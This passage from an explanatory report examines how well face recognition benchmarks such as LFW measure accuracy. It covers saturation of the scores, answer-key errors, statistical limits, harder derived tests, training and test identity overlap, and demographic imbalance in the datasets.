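After that, developers improved their scores mostly by adding training data. Zhou, Cao and Yin, at the Chinese company Megvii, reached 99.50% with a plain ten-layer network and 5 million celebrity photographs (*Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, 2015). When they trained the network on randomly chosen groups of 4,000 to 16,000 people, its LFW accuracy rose steadily with the number of people. Several elaborate techniques from earlier papers added little once the team had that much data. Google's FaceNet then scored 99.63%, which *Cross-Age LFW* (Zheng, Deng and Hu, 2017) counts as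 22 errors. Google had trained it on 200 million photographs of 8 million people, according to an early draft of *MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015).

| Year | System | LFW accuracy | Pairs wrong out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Nowak and Jurie | 72.45% | 1,653 |
| 2011 | face.com | 91.3% | 522 |
| 2014 | DeepFace | 97.35% | 159 |
| 2015 | Megvii | 99.50% | 30 |
| 2015 | FaceNet | 99.63% | 22 |
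| 2024 | Best of fifteen public models | 99.82% | 11 |

A newer model than these can gain at most eleven pairs.

### Did programs overtake people?

The human accuracy usually cited for LFW comes from a 2009 experiment. Zhang's account in *A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition* says that ten people judged each of the 6,000 pairs and rated their confidence. People got 99.20% right on the original images and 97.53% on images cropped tightly around the face, so the errors rose from 48 to 148. This fits the finding that people did well when they could see only the hair, clothes and background.

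Taigman and colleagues compared DeepFace with the lower figure, which was fair because their program also used only the face. DeepFace fell just short of it. Megvii's system and FaceNet beat both figures, and papers from 2015 onwards routinely describe programs as surpassing people on LFW.

That claim needs care for two reasons. First, the researchers averaged ten answers to each pair, which helps to remove outliers, as Miller and colleagues point out, so neither human figure is what one person would score. Second, people scored higher in a later survey, reported in *Fine-grained face verification* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2017), reaching 99.85% on LFW under controlled conditions. On 6,000 pairs that would be nine errors, two fewer than the best model of 2024. Whether any program has beaten people on LFW therefore depends on which survey is used, and a gap of two pairs is too small to settle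 it.

### Eleven errors

An accuracy of 99.82% means 5,989 correct answers out of 6,000, or eleven errors. LFW's makers know of seven pairs that the answer key wrongly lists as the same person. A program that rightly called all seven different would be marked wrong on each, so only four of its eleven errors would be real. A program with the same score that agreed with the key on all seven would have made 18 real errors, because those seven wrong answers were marked correct.

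Chance also affects the score. At this accuracy, a fresh draw of 6,000 similar pairs would typically move it by about 0.055 percentage points, or a little over three pairs (the square root of 0.9982 × 0.0018 ÷ 6,000). The fifteen models differ by only five pairs from best to worst. If the best model got right every pair the worst one did, plus five more, the two would disagree on only those five. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way about once in 16 tries. That misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance, and picking out the best and worst of fifteen models makes a gap this large even more likely by chance.

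The test is also too small to measure a low FMR. View 2 has 3,000 impostor pairs, so the smallest measurable FMR above zero is one in 3,000. A program that makes no false matches on these pairs could still have a true FMR of about one in 1,000, because a program with that rate would make none in 3,000 pairs about 5% of the time.

This limit comes from the protocol. LFW's 13,233 images can form about 87.5 million pairs, nearly all of them showing two different people. Zhang cites an earlier complaint that the standard test leaves most of that data unused.

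### Strangers who look nothing alike

LFW's makers drew the impostor pairs at random, so many of them are easy. Taigman and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the people in LFW are male. At that ratio, two people drawn at random differ in sex 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and a program can reject those pairs without recognising either person.

Zheng and colleagues measured the accuracy of this kind of shortcut using only each person's sex, race, and apparent age as estimated by a program. They classified a pair as different people if the sex or race differed or the age gap exceeded ten years, and as a match otherwise. This rule was correct on 86.23% of LFW pairs, nearly 14 points more than Nowak and Jurie's method.

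The ten-year limit may make the rule look slightly more accurate than it is, since Zheng and colleagues seem to have chosen it after looking at the age gaps in the same pairs. The average estimated gap was 4.94 years for genuine pairs and 14.85 for impostor pairs. The gap for genuine pairs is suspiciously large for photographs that a program collected over about two years. Some were archive pictures, but much of the gap is probably error in the age estimates.

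The shortcut helps explain why scores in the 80s came fairly easily, but it can't explain 99.8%. The shortcut gets 826 pairs wrong, so a model with eleven errors must have got at least 815 of those right by some other means.

A program could also raise its score by comparing backgrounds, so *LFWcrop Face Dataset* removes most of the background. It keeps the same box from every image, about 11% of the picture, chosen to fit 40 random LFW faces. Backgrounds probably contribute little to the scores of DeepFace or Megvii's system, because both compare cropped faces. They are a bigger concern for a program that uses the whole image.

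### Replacing the easy pairs

A person trying to pass as somebody else would presumably choose someone they resemble. Deng and colleagues therefore made a new test, Fine-Grained LFW (FGLFW), which replaced LFW's random impostor pairs with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people. Crowdworkers picked these pairs from LFW's own images.

People's accuracy fell from 99.85% to 92.03%, or about 469 more errors in 6,000 pairs. If they did no worse on the genuine pairs, the look-alikes fooled them about 16% of the time. The programs' accuracy fell by about 10% to 20%. People and programs made different mistakes. When the team combined people's scores with those of its own neural network, accuracy rose from 92% to 96%.

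For Cross-Age LFW (CALFW), Zheng and colleagues changed the genuine pairs as well. 300 student volunteers searched the web for pictures of people in LFW, adding words such as "young" and "childhood" to the names. The team chose the two pictures of each person that looked furthest apart in age, and made impostor pairs from people of the same sex and race. The three-fact rule got 51.80% right, barely better than guessing, even after the team adjusted the rule's age limit for the new pairs.

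| Network | LFW | CALFW |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 97.85% | 86.50% |
| Noisy Softmax | 99.18% | 82.52% |

The network that did better on LFW did worse on CALFW. Two networks are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a lead of more than a point on LFW may not carry over. The design can't separate the effect of age from that of the closer impostors, because Zheng and colleagues changed both at once. They also took the pictures from different sources.

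A companion test, Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW), pairs photographs of heads turned in very different directions. The fifteen models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 94.04% on CPLFW and 96.09% on CALFW. On CALFW, all fifteen scored within 0.21 points of one another. They may be failing on much the same pairs, some of which could be mislabeled or impossible to judge. If so, scores on CALFW have little room left to improve.

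### A million strangers

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues tested systems on the same 80 celebrities while increasing the number of distractors, which were photographs of other people. The celebrities were 40 women and 40 men, with 50 photographs each. The researchers added one photograph of a celebrity to a gallery of distractors and used the other 49 as probes, then repeated this for every photograph. A system succeeded if it ranked the right person above every distractor.

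With ten distractors, which the team considered equivalent to LFW, the top systems all succeeded more than 95% of the time. With a million, their success rates differed more. The team also ran the test with FG-NET, a set of 975 photographs of 82 people at different ages.

| System | Training photographs | Celebrities, a million distractors | FG-NET, a million distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceN, large model | 18.4 million | 73.30% | 52.71% |
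| FaceNet | More than 500 million | 70.49% | 74.59% |
| FaceAll | 838,776 | 64.80% | 25.02% |
| BareBonesFR | 365,495 | 59.36% | 12.31% |
| FaceN, small model | 494,414 | 58.2% | 29.16% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.70% | 15.77% |

A larger gallery created more chances of a false match, although the individual comparisons didn't get harder. Even a false match rate of one in 100,000 produces about ten false matches among a million distractors. LFW can't measure a rate that low, so systems that looked alike on LFW could differ by 40 points with a million distractors.

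The systems' scores differed more on FG-NET. FaceNet did slightly better on it than on the celebrity photographs, while most of the others lost more than half their accuracy. Systems matched photographs more reliably when the age gap was small. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues suggest that the systems may have differed because some were trained mainly on celebrities and others on photographs across many ages.

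The programs' losses at scale are not evidence that people would have done better. In the early draft, Miller and colleagues spent $10,000 testing human searchers. Online workers first picked out possible matches for 100 celebrities, each hidden among 10,000 distractors, and then compared the candidates with one another. They ranked the right person first 23.9% of the time and in the top ten 91.13% of the time. In the same draft, FaceNet succeeded 75% of the time with a hundred times as many distractors. A trained examiner might do much better than these workers, who earned a cent for every ten pairs in the first round.

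### An identity check in China

Zhou and colleagues also tested their system on a task close to their company's business, a simulated security check using photographs of Chinese people gathered offline. They set the threshold so that the system would accept only one impostor in 100,000. The system had scored 99.50% on LFW, but in this test it recognised 66% of genuine pairs, so at a real gate with similar photographs it would turn away about one genuine user in three.

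The gap between 99.50% and 66% overstates the effect of the photographs, because LFW accuracy counts both false matches and missed matches at a balanced threshold, while the 66% is the share of same-person pairs the system accepted at a very strict one. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy on the Chinese photographs at a balanced threshold, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the stricter threshold and how much from the photographs.

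Zhou and colleagues partly blame the training photographs. Many of the failures involved people photographed at different ages, and the training set, taken from the web, had few such examples. They describe the celebrities in such collections as "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful". The finding is more credible because it comes from a company reporting a weakness in its own product, but the study doesn't give the number of people or pairs in the test.

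Zhou and colleagues also showed the machine's failures to people, who solved 90% of them. The researchers took this as a sign that the machine was still far behind. Zhang reached a similar conclusion by testing people on low-quality images from pairs that the best of four models had got wrong. The design of both comparisons favours people. If two judges are equally good but make different mistakes, either one will look better on a test made up of the other's failures. A fair comparison would also include the pairs that people get wrong and the machine gets right.

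In the Megvii study, Zhou and colleagues thought about 99.7% was a reasonable upper limit for LFW, because some of the remaining pairs required outside knowledge, such as having seen Nicole Kidman made up as Virginia Woolf. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested scored above that limit. The higher scores may come from better networks, but they may also come from training sets that include celebrities who also appear in LFW.

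### Hard pairs in good photographs

Some researchers made harder tests by blurring LFW's faces or adding artificial masks. Wu and colleagues wanted pairs that were difficult even in clear photographs, and neither trivial nor hopeless, hence "Goldilocks". They built three tests with LFW's format of 6,000 pairs:

- Hadrian uses police mugshots of men. Genuine pairs show a man clean-shaven in one picture and fully bearded in the other, and impostor pairs show two bearded men.
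- Eclipse uses mugshots of men and women without facial hair. In a genuine pair, one face is bright and the other dark. In an impostor pair, both are bright or both are dark.
- ND-Twins uses photographs of twins taken at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. Genuine pairs differ in head position or combine an indoor picture with an outdoor one.

The mugshots have plain grey backgrounds and mostly frontal faces. For Hadrian, the team excluded genuine pairs taken more than five years apart and let no photograph appear in more than six pairs. People then checked the selected pairs and removed 44 with doubtful identities and hundreds in which the beards weren't as intended.

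Mugshots might have been hard for these models simply because the models had trained on web pictures. The team checked this by selecting 6,000 mugshot pairs without regard to beards or brightness.

| Test | Average of fifteen models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random mugshot pairs | 99.82% | 99.78–99.85% |
| LFW | 99.79% | 99.73–99.82% |
| Hadrian | 92.62% | 90.40–95.68% |
| Eclipse | 82.81% | 81.73–84.12% |
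| ND-Twins | 71.56% | 65.73–84.67% |

The random mugshots were as easy as LFW, so the other tests were hard because of how their pairs were chosen. The random mugshots also provide some of the best evidence in the models' favour. The two people in each impostor pair had the same sex and racial category, so the models could not have relied on the shortcuts that Zheng and colleagues found in LFW, yet they made only about eleven errors in 6,000.

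The low scores depend partly on how the pairs were chosen. For Eclipse, the team used a recognition model to select the hardest pairs, so the 82.81% accuracy doesn't apply to all pairs in which one photograph is darker than the other. The ND-Twins pairs were also selected for difficulty. No model did better than guessing on the first version, which contained only the hardest pairs, and the team then loosened the selection. Hadrian is easier to interpret because the team drew candidate pairs at random from the men with the right beards, leaving out only pairs whose similarity scores suggested a wrong name.

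These tests are more useful for comparing models. ArcFace and CurricularFace, trained on different large datasets, both scored 99.82% on LFW. On Hadrian, ArcFace scored 95.68% and CurricularFace scored 90.40%, a difference of about 317 pairs.

### Was LFW meant to settle this?

On LFW's website, Huang and colleagues give a good answer to much of this criticism. They say they published the benchmark to help researchers make progress in verification, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment", and that it is too small to show that a product has been thoroughly tested. By that standard, a benchmark that programs eventually solve has served its purpose, provided that the gains were real.

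There is decent evidence that face recognition systems were improving on more than LFW. Taigman and colleagues also tested DeepFace on YouTube Faces, which uses pairs of videos with blurrier images. DeepFace got 91.4% right, up from 79.7% for the best earlier method. That cut the errors by more than half, compared with about a quarter on LFW. On CALFW, the two networks that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2017 scored 86.50% and 82.52%, while the models of 2024 averaged 96.09%. Look-alikes also became easier for the systems to tell apart, and Wu and colleagues report that current models score above 96% on the set that Deng's team built.

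None of this shows that LFW caused the progress. Training sets grew much larger over the same years, and neural networks were improving at many other visual tasks. CALFW, FGLFW and YouTube Faces also draw on the same celebrities as LFW, so a model trained on more photos of those people would score higher on all four. The mugshots avoid that problem, but Wu and colleagues didn't run older models on them, so the mugshot results can't show how much models had improved.

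The evidence best supports the makers when differences in score are large. On MegaFace, two simple methods that had scored 70% and 89% on LFW found the right person among a million distractors less than 10% of the time, far behind systems that had scored above 95% on LFW. By about 2015, LFW was no longer a useful guide to differences among the leading systems. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues called the public tests mostly saturated and built one that also limits a system's running time to 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds.

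LFW takes little effort to run, and a developer can still use it to catch faults. If a new model scores 97%, something has probably gone wrong with its training or face alignment. A score of 99.8% only means that the developer should move on to a harder test.

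## How far do repeated pictures and familiar people inflate scores?

Repeated photographs have hardly changed error rates in tests that researchers have run with and without them. Familiar people, whose pictures a model has seen in training, inflate scores more. They add about one percentage point or less to accuracy on LFW and the tests derived from it. But in a November 2026 experiment, a model's missed matches at a very strict threshold rose almost 14-fold when researchers removed familiar people from the test.

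### Why datasets share people

Anyone who needs dozens of named photographs of each person has to pick people with many pictures online, so different datasets include many of the same people. Dataset makers also reuse sources. Zhu and colleagues took names from Microsoft's list and from IMDb, which had already been a source for CASIA-WebFace. Datasets can also share photographs, because the same agency picture appears on many websites.

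Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the people in five test sets of masked faces and found that the overlap depended heavily on the source of each set. Two of the sets came from lists of Chinese celebrities, and 60.0% and 49.3% of their people appeared to be in WebFace42M. The figures were 0%, 0% and 0.3% for the other three, which contain photographs taken for the purpose.

### Copies of the same photograph

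Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024), in *Double Trouble?*, searched five web-scraped datasets for copies, first in the original images and then in the aligned faces. They found exact copies by comparing file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that are always the same for identical files. For near duplicates they used image hashes, which change little when somebody rescales or recompresses a picture. Image hashes sometimes group pictures of different people, so they used a recognition model to remove faces that didn't match the rest of their group. They then kept the picture with the best estimated quality from each group of near duplicates.

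| Dataset | Images | Copies under one name | Copies under different names | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 13,233 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| TinyFace (low-resolution faces) | 15,975 | 662 | 53 | 354 |
| Adience (made for estimating age and sex) | 19,370 | 1,609 | 4 | 912 |
| CASIA-WebFace | 494,414 | 9,614 | 288 | 5,032 |
| C-MS-Celeb (a cleaned MS-Celeb-1M) | 6,464,016 | 753,277 | 166,117 | 531,018 |

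The two middle columns count every image that has a copy, originals included. LFW therefore seems to contain three photographs that appear twice under the same name and three more that each appear under two different names. Its makers had removed copies by eye and evidently missed very few. C-MS-Celeb lost 8% of its images.

A copy under the same name creates a genuine pair that any program gets right, while a copy under another name creates an impostor pair that a good program is bound to match, which counts as an error. These effects on the score partly cancel out. Schlett and colleagues measured the net effect on four of the datasets, leaving out LFW because it had so few copies. The equal error rate changed by less than 0.2 points in each, rising in two and falling in two.

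Removing duplicates had a larger effect in one test on C-MS-Celeb. At a threshold that allows one false match in a thousand, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from 12.8% to 15.4% when Schlett and colleagues kept one copy of each duplicated picture, but fell to 12.6% when they removed every copy. They don't discuss the discrepancy.

The experiment would have missed much of any effect from copied pictures. It put each person's pictures in file order and compared only neighbours, so a copy produced an easy pair only if it sat next to the original. It also tested a finished model, so it couldn't show how copies affect training.

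Copies shared *between* datasets are a separate worry, because a model may have trained on a photograph that is also in the test. Schlett and colleagues found no such copies among the original images but some among the aligned faces, mostly between CASIA-WebFace and C-MS-Celeb. Hashing probably misses many copies. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) used a face matcher and human checkers in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, and found copies of 384 LFW photographs in MS1MV2, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

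### Familiar people and ordinary accuracy

Some early teams tried to keep test subjects out of their training data by comparing names. *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy* (2015) describes doing this for LFW, as Yi and colleagues did with CASIA-WebFace. But name matching misses some people. In *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) still found 17 LFW people in CASIA-WebFace, along with 42 of the 80 celebrities in MegaFace's main test. When they removed these people and retrained their model, its success rate among a million distractors fell from 75.23% to 72.47%. If the whole drop came from the 42 celebrities, the success rate for them fell by about five percentage points.

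Larger training sets share more people with the test sets. *Loss Function Search for Face Recognition* (2020) reports removing 696 people from CASIA-WebFace and 14,718 from a version of MS-Celeb-1M before testing on nine benchmarks.

Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, kept the model fixed and compared two groups of test subjects. They matched names to split the people in VGGFace2 into those who were in an ArcFace model's training data and those who were not. From each group they drew 500 men and 500 women, with 50 pictures per person, and added the pictures one at a time to a million distractors. The model ranked the right picture first 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% for the others. The gap was 1.2 percentage points for men and 6.8 for women.

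That comparison can't show that training caused the gap. People missing from Microsoft's list are probably less famous, and a search for a less famous person may return worse pictures or more pictures of other people. Name matching also puts some familiar people in the wrong group, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Wu and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. For every image in LFW's 6,000 test pairs, they used a face matcher to find the two most similar images in MS1MV2, and people then judged all 24,000 matches. They found 2,009 LFW people in MS1MV2. They report this as 46.93% of the people in LFW, but it is actually 46.93% of the 4,281 people in the test pairs, a count given in *Face Search at Scale* (2015). It is 35% of all 5,749 people in LFW, though Wu and colleagues didn't search for the ones outside the test pairs.

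The 2,009 people occupied 2,195 folders in MS1MV2 because some people's images were split across several folders. Arnold Schwarzenegger had at least three. Wu and colleagues made one training set without these folders. For another, they kept the familiar people, merged the split folders, and dropped 2,195 other folders at random. They trained six recognition methods on each set and tested them on LFW and four harder tests with the same people.

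| Test | What makes it harder | Published gain from familiar people (points) | Gain averaged over the six methods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CPLFW | Different poses | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| CALFW | Different ages | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| MLFW | Artificial masks | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| TALFW | Added noise that confuses recognition models | 0.95 | 1.02 |

Wu and colleagues present the published gains of 0.04 to 1.01 points as averages over the six methods, but nine of the ten averages used to calculate them are the scores of one method, CosFace. The last column comes from their results for all six methods.

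On the two hardest tests, every method did better after training on the familiar people. If familiarity made no difference, the chance of this happening on a given test would be 1 in 64. The gains on LFW and CALFW are too small to distinguish from variation between training runs, because Wu and colleagues report only one score for each combination.

They also trained on a third set, which kept the familiar people in their split folders, as in the version of MS1MV2 that researchers use. Average accuracy was 0.03 points higher on LFW than with those people removed, but 0.07 points lower on CPLFW and 0.01 lower on CALFW. They don't report this set's results on the two hardest tests. Familiar people therefore probably add almost nothing to the high LFW scores of models trained on MS1MV2.

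### A calibrated search

To test whether familiar people matter more at very low false match rates, Dai and colleagues first had to find them. Zhu and colleagues had said they removed anybody from WebFace42M whose similarity to a person in a common test set, including IJB-C, was above 0.7, but they picked that cut-off by hand. When a program compares a face with two million others, the best match may score quite high even if the person isn't among them.

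Dai and colleagues measured how high a person's best match with someone else scores. They took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, excluded each person's own entry, and searched for the best match among the rest. Half of these matches scored above 0.396, but only one in a thousand scored above 0.521, so they used 0.521 as the cut-off. They searched with a model trained on a different dataset, because a model trained on WebFace42M would recognise the people in its training data too readily.

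Dai and colleagues then compared up to eight pictures of each person in IJB-C with one picture of each person in WebFace42M. The search flagged 510 of 3,567 people, or 14.3%. The published count for IJB-C is 3,531, but the files contain 36 extra groups of images. The search flagged almost nobody in LFW, so Zhu and colleagues' removal of overlapping people had worked there. In IJB-C, 148 people scored above 0.7, and Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the removal never happened as described. That doesn't quite follow, because Zhu and colleagues compared average embeddings, while Dai and colleagues compared single pictures and used a different model.

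One reviewer looked at a sample of 100 flagged people without seeing the scores. In 42 cases the reviewer couldn't judge the match, because the training picture was blank, badly blurred or otherwise unusable. In 40 of the other 58 cases, the pictures showed the same person. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Dai and colleagues estimated that 69.2% of the flags were correct, which implies that about 9.9% of the people in IJB-C were in the training data.

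If all the cases the reviewer couldn't judge were false alarms, the figure would be about 7%, and if all were correct, about 11%. Those cases seem more likely to be false alarms, since a match to a blank picture is unlikely to mean anything. But the search used only one picture per training subject and must have missed some people. Human reviewers also miss matches. Wu and colleagues rechecked pairs that their annotators had labelled as different people but their matcher had scored above 0.8, and believed that some showed the same person.

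### What happens at a strict threshold

To measure the effect on scores, Dai and colleagues trained a model only on WebFace42M and tested it on MS1MV3, which is normally a training set. The search flagged 88.6% of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3 as familiar. They measured the FNMR for everyone, then removed the flagged people and the remaining duplicates, which left 10,102 people.

| FMR | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, familiar people removed | Increase |
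|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The reason is how the threshold is set. For an FMR of one in a million, a tester ranks the impostor pairs by similarity and sets the threshold so that only one in a million scores above it. The threshold therefore depends on a handful of look-alikes.

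Training pushes the people in the training data apart, including look-alikes, but look-alikes the model has never seen stay close together. People who don't look alike are far apart either way. In Dai and colleagues' data, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar impostor pairs were nearly identical up to the top one in a thousand. At the top one in a million, familiar pairs scored 0.31 and unfamiliar pairs 0.53. When the test contained mostly familiar people, a threshold of 0.34 kept false matches to one in a million, and nearly all genuine pairs scored above it. Without familiar people, the threshold had to rise to 0.53, and many genuine pairs fell below it.

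Training also pulls pictures of the same person together. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 models and checked whether pictures of training subjects formed tighter clusters than pictures of other people from the same dataset. With 1,000 training subjects, cluster shape distinguished them from the others almost perfectly. With 100,000, the best single measure ranked a training subject above an unseen person 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

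When Dai and colleagues removed the familiar people but kept the old threshold for a false match rate of one in a million, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from 1.38% to 4.72%, because unfamiliar people's genuine pairs scored lower. Raising the threshold then increased the FNMR to 19.14%. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the new threshold accounted for very little of the increase.

The remaining people may also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to training. Many people in MS1MV3 but not in WebFace42M were probably on Zhu and colleagues' original list but were removed by automatic cleaning, which tended to drop people with very varied pictures or close look-alikes.

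Dai and colleagues tested 20 random groups of the same size, whose false non-match rate stayed between 1.24% and 1.87% at a false match rate of one in a million. This rules out group size as the cause, but not difficulty, because the random groups consisted mostly of familiar people.

Another of their results suggests that difficulty played some part. They ran the same test on a public model trained on only 600,000 of the two million or so people in WebFace42M. This model had presumably trained on fewer of the flagged people, yet at one in 10,000 its FNMR rose as much as the main model's, by 3.7 times. At one in a million it rose by 6.6 times, less than half the main model's increase, as would be expected if familiarity mattered. Testing a model trained on neither group could show how much of the increase is due to difficulty.

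Familiar people can also distort comparisons between models. At a false match rate of one in a million, the public model missed 3.2 times as many genuine pairs as the main model on the full test, but only 1.5 times as many after the familiar people were removed.

Nobody else can easily repeat the work. Dai and colleagues downloaded WebFace42M in December 2024, and its official site has since gone offline.

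### How many people does a low false match rate need?

A test also needs enough different people to measure a very low FMR. The 3,531 people in IJB-C can form 3,531 × 3,530 ÷ 2 = 6,232,215 pairs of strangers. At an FMR of one in a million, about six of those pairs should produce false matches. Chance would often make that four or nine, so the estimate is very rough. Computer vision researchers commonly ask for at least ten expected errors, or 30 under a stricter rule.

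| FMR | People needed to expect ten false matches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 448 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,415 |
| 1 in a million | 4,473 |
| 1 in 100 million | 44,722 |

More pictures of the same people add many comparisons but much less independent evidence. IJB-C's official test has 15.6 million impostor comparisons, which pair pictures of different people, but the same people appear in many of them, and someone with a common-looking face may cause several of the false matches. By repeatedly resampling the people, Dai and colleagues estimated that, at a false match rate of one in a million, these comparisons are equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones. That many would be expected to produce fewer than three false matches.

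The same limit applies to a larger LFW test called BLUFR. Yi and colleagues report that each BLUFR trial has about 47 million impostor scores, compared with 3,000 in the standard test. But *Face Search at Scale* reports an average of 4,249 people per trial, who form only nine million pairs, so many of the scores compare the same two people again. BLUFR is still much more informative than the standard test. A commercial program that scored 90.35% on the standard test accepted only 58.56% of genuine pairs on BLUFR at an FMR of one in a thousand.

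Dai and colleagues built a larger test by searching WebFace42M for people in MS1MV3 and removing them. They then drew 150,000 of the remaining people, enough to measure an FMR of one in 100 million for models trained on MS1MV3. The choice of pictures changed the FNMR of one such model 22-fold, a larger difference than removing familiar people made. At an FMR of one in a million, its FNMR was 18.52% with four random pictures of each person and 0.85% with the first four in each person's folder, which tend to be more alike.

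### Why the small and large estimates are compatible

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy at a balanced threshold, where the rare look-alikes that dominate a strict test have little effect. LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs also include too few look-alikes to affect the score much. The two groups also express their results differently. At an FMR of one in 10,000, Dai and colleagues' 3.6-fold increase amounts to 1.2 percentage points, close to the largest average gain in Wu and colleagues' tests. The increase becomes large only at one in a million, where it reaches 17.8 points.

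The 14-fold increase also shouldn't be applied to IJB-C, because it comes from a test in which nearly nine in ten people were familiar. Only about 1.3% of pairs in MS1MV3 consist of two unfamiliar people (0.114 × 0.114), so the model had already separated most of the look-alikes that would have set the threshold. If 9.9% of the people in IJB-C are familiar, about 81% of its pairs consist of two unfamiliar people. The test then already includes most of the look-alikes that the model confuses, so removing the familiar people should move the threshold only slightly.

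## Who is in the pictures, and what does that hide about errors?

Most of LFW's images show white men, and about two-thirds show people over 40. A program could fail far more often with women, children or Black people than with white men and still score above 99%. To find out whether it does, researchers need a test that, unlike LFW, includes enough people from each group.

### LFW's make-up

The LFW team published no figures for sex, age or ethnicity when it released the dataset. Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University supplied some in a 2014 technical report, and Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, repeated them. Gebru's team proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component, explaining who made it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. They wrote one for LFW as an example, with these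 shares:

| Characteristic | Share |
|---|---|
| Male | 77.5% |
| Female | 22.5% |
| White | 83.5% |
| Black | 8.47% |
| Asian | 8.03% |
| Aged 0–20 | 1.57% |
| Aged 21–40 | 31.63% |
| Aged 41–60 | 45.58% |
| Over 60 | 21.2% |

The datasheet labels these as shares of people, but they are almost certainly shares of images. *Local Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) counts 2,977 images of women among LFW's 13,233, which is 22.5%. *AFIF4* (2017) counts 1,477 women and 4,272 men, so women make up 25.7% of the people.

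*Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017), a later paper from Han and Jain's group, seems to make the same mistake with age, counting images as people. It reports that 209 of the 5,749 people in LFW, or 3.6%, are aged 20 or under. But 209 of the 13,233 images would be 1.6%, which fits the datasheet.

Huang and colleagues now warn on the LFW website that the dataset has "very few children, no babies, very few people over the age of 80" and relatively few women. They add that many ethnic groups hardly appear or don't appear at all, and that they did not design LFW to support firm conclusions about subgroups.

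### Who decides which group a face belongs to?

Han and Jain's group paid three online workers to judge each picture, then averaged their guesses at age and took the majority view on sex and race. Gonzalez-Sosa, Fierrez and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild*, had one person label LFW, using fixed criteria to limit subjectivity. The criteria for race were crude. For instance, white skin made somebody "Caucasian" and "slanted" eyes made somebody "Asian".

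| Label | Three workers per image | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 22.5% | 22% |
| White or Caucasian | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Black | 8.47% | 4% |
| Asian | 8.03% | 5.5% |
| Indian | Not listed | 2% |
| Other | Not listed | 7% |

The two sets of labels agree closely about sex but not about the smaller ethnic groups. The workers' labels imply about 1,120 images of Black people, and the annotator's imply about 530. Two researchers who used different labels to calculate a program's error rate for Black people in LFW could therefore be testing it on quite different sets of faces. Part of the disagreement may come from the categories, because the workers' three racial shares add up to exactly 100%, which leaves nobody in any other group.

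Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues describe every label except age as straightforward, but the comparison doesn't support that. Age was even harder to label. The annotator sometimes put the same person, such as the actress Drew Barrymore, in different age groups in different photographs.

Automatic labels can be worse. When Gonzalez-Sosa's team tried Face++, a commercial system, its labels matched the annotator's for 88% of white faces and 76% of Black faces. By the annotator's figures, 1,000 LFW images would include 815 white faces and 40 Black ones. Face++ would label about 30 of the 40 Black faces correctly and mislabel about 96 of the white ones. If it labeled half of those 96 white faces as Black, its "Black" group would contain more white faces than Black ones.

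Mistakes in names can also affect some groups more than others. For *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), Dooley, Downing and colleagues hand-checked LFW and CelebA, a larger celebrity dataset. When one person appeared under two spellings, the name was nearly always unfamiliar to English speakers, as with the footballer Mesut Özil. LFW's own list of known errors includes three East Asian people who were each filed under two versions of their name: Wang Nan, Wang Yingfan and Choi Sung-hong.

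If one person's photos are filed under two names and a test treats the names as different people, it counts a program's correct match between them as a false match. These extra errors raise the measured error rate for the group with the misfiled names.

### Why are there so many middle-aged white men?

News coverage explains much of the imbalance. Most of the photographs come from 2002 and 2003, when the Iraq war and the lead-up to it kept a few leaders constantly in the papers. George W. Bush, Colin Powell, Tony Blair, Donald Rumsfeld and Gerhard Schröder account for 1,140 of LFW's images. Without these five men, women's share of the images would rise from 22.5% to 24.6%, close to their 25.7% share of the people pictured.

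LFW has nearly three men for every woman, an imbalance that a few leaders can't explain. Men held most of the prominent posts in governments and armies, and male athletes got more coverage. Children rarely make the news under their own names. These reasons are plausible, but the LFW team did not measure how much each contributed.

Face detectors may have added to the imbalance. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) points out that any systematic error in a detector carries over into the datasets people build with it. The Viola–Jones detector relies on contrast, which may be too weak in an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person. But the LFW team did not count the faces the detector missed, so its effect on the dataset is unknown. To measure that effect, somebody would have to label the people in the raw news photographs and check which ones the detector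 missed.

Datasets made by photographing volunteers can be racially unbalanced too. The colour version of FERET has about one African man for every ten white men, and one African woman for every six white women, according to *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*.

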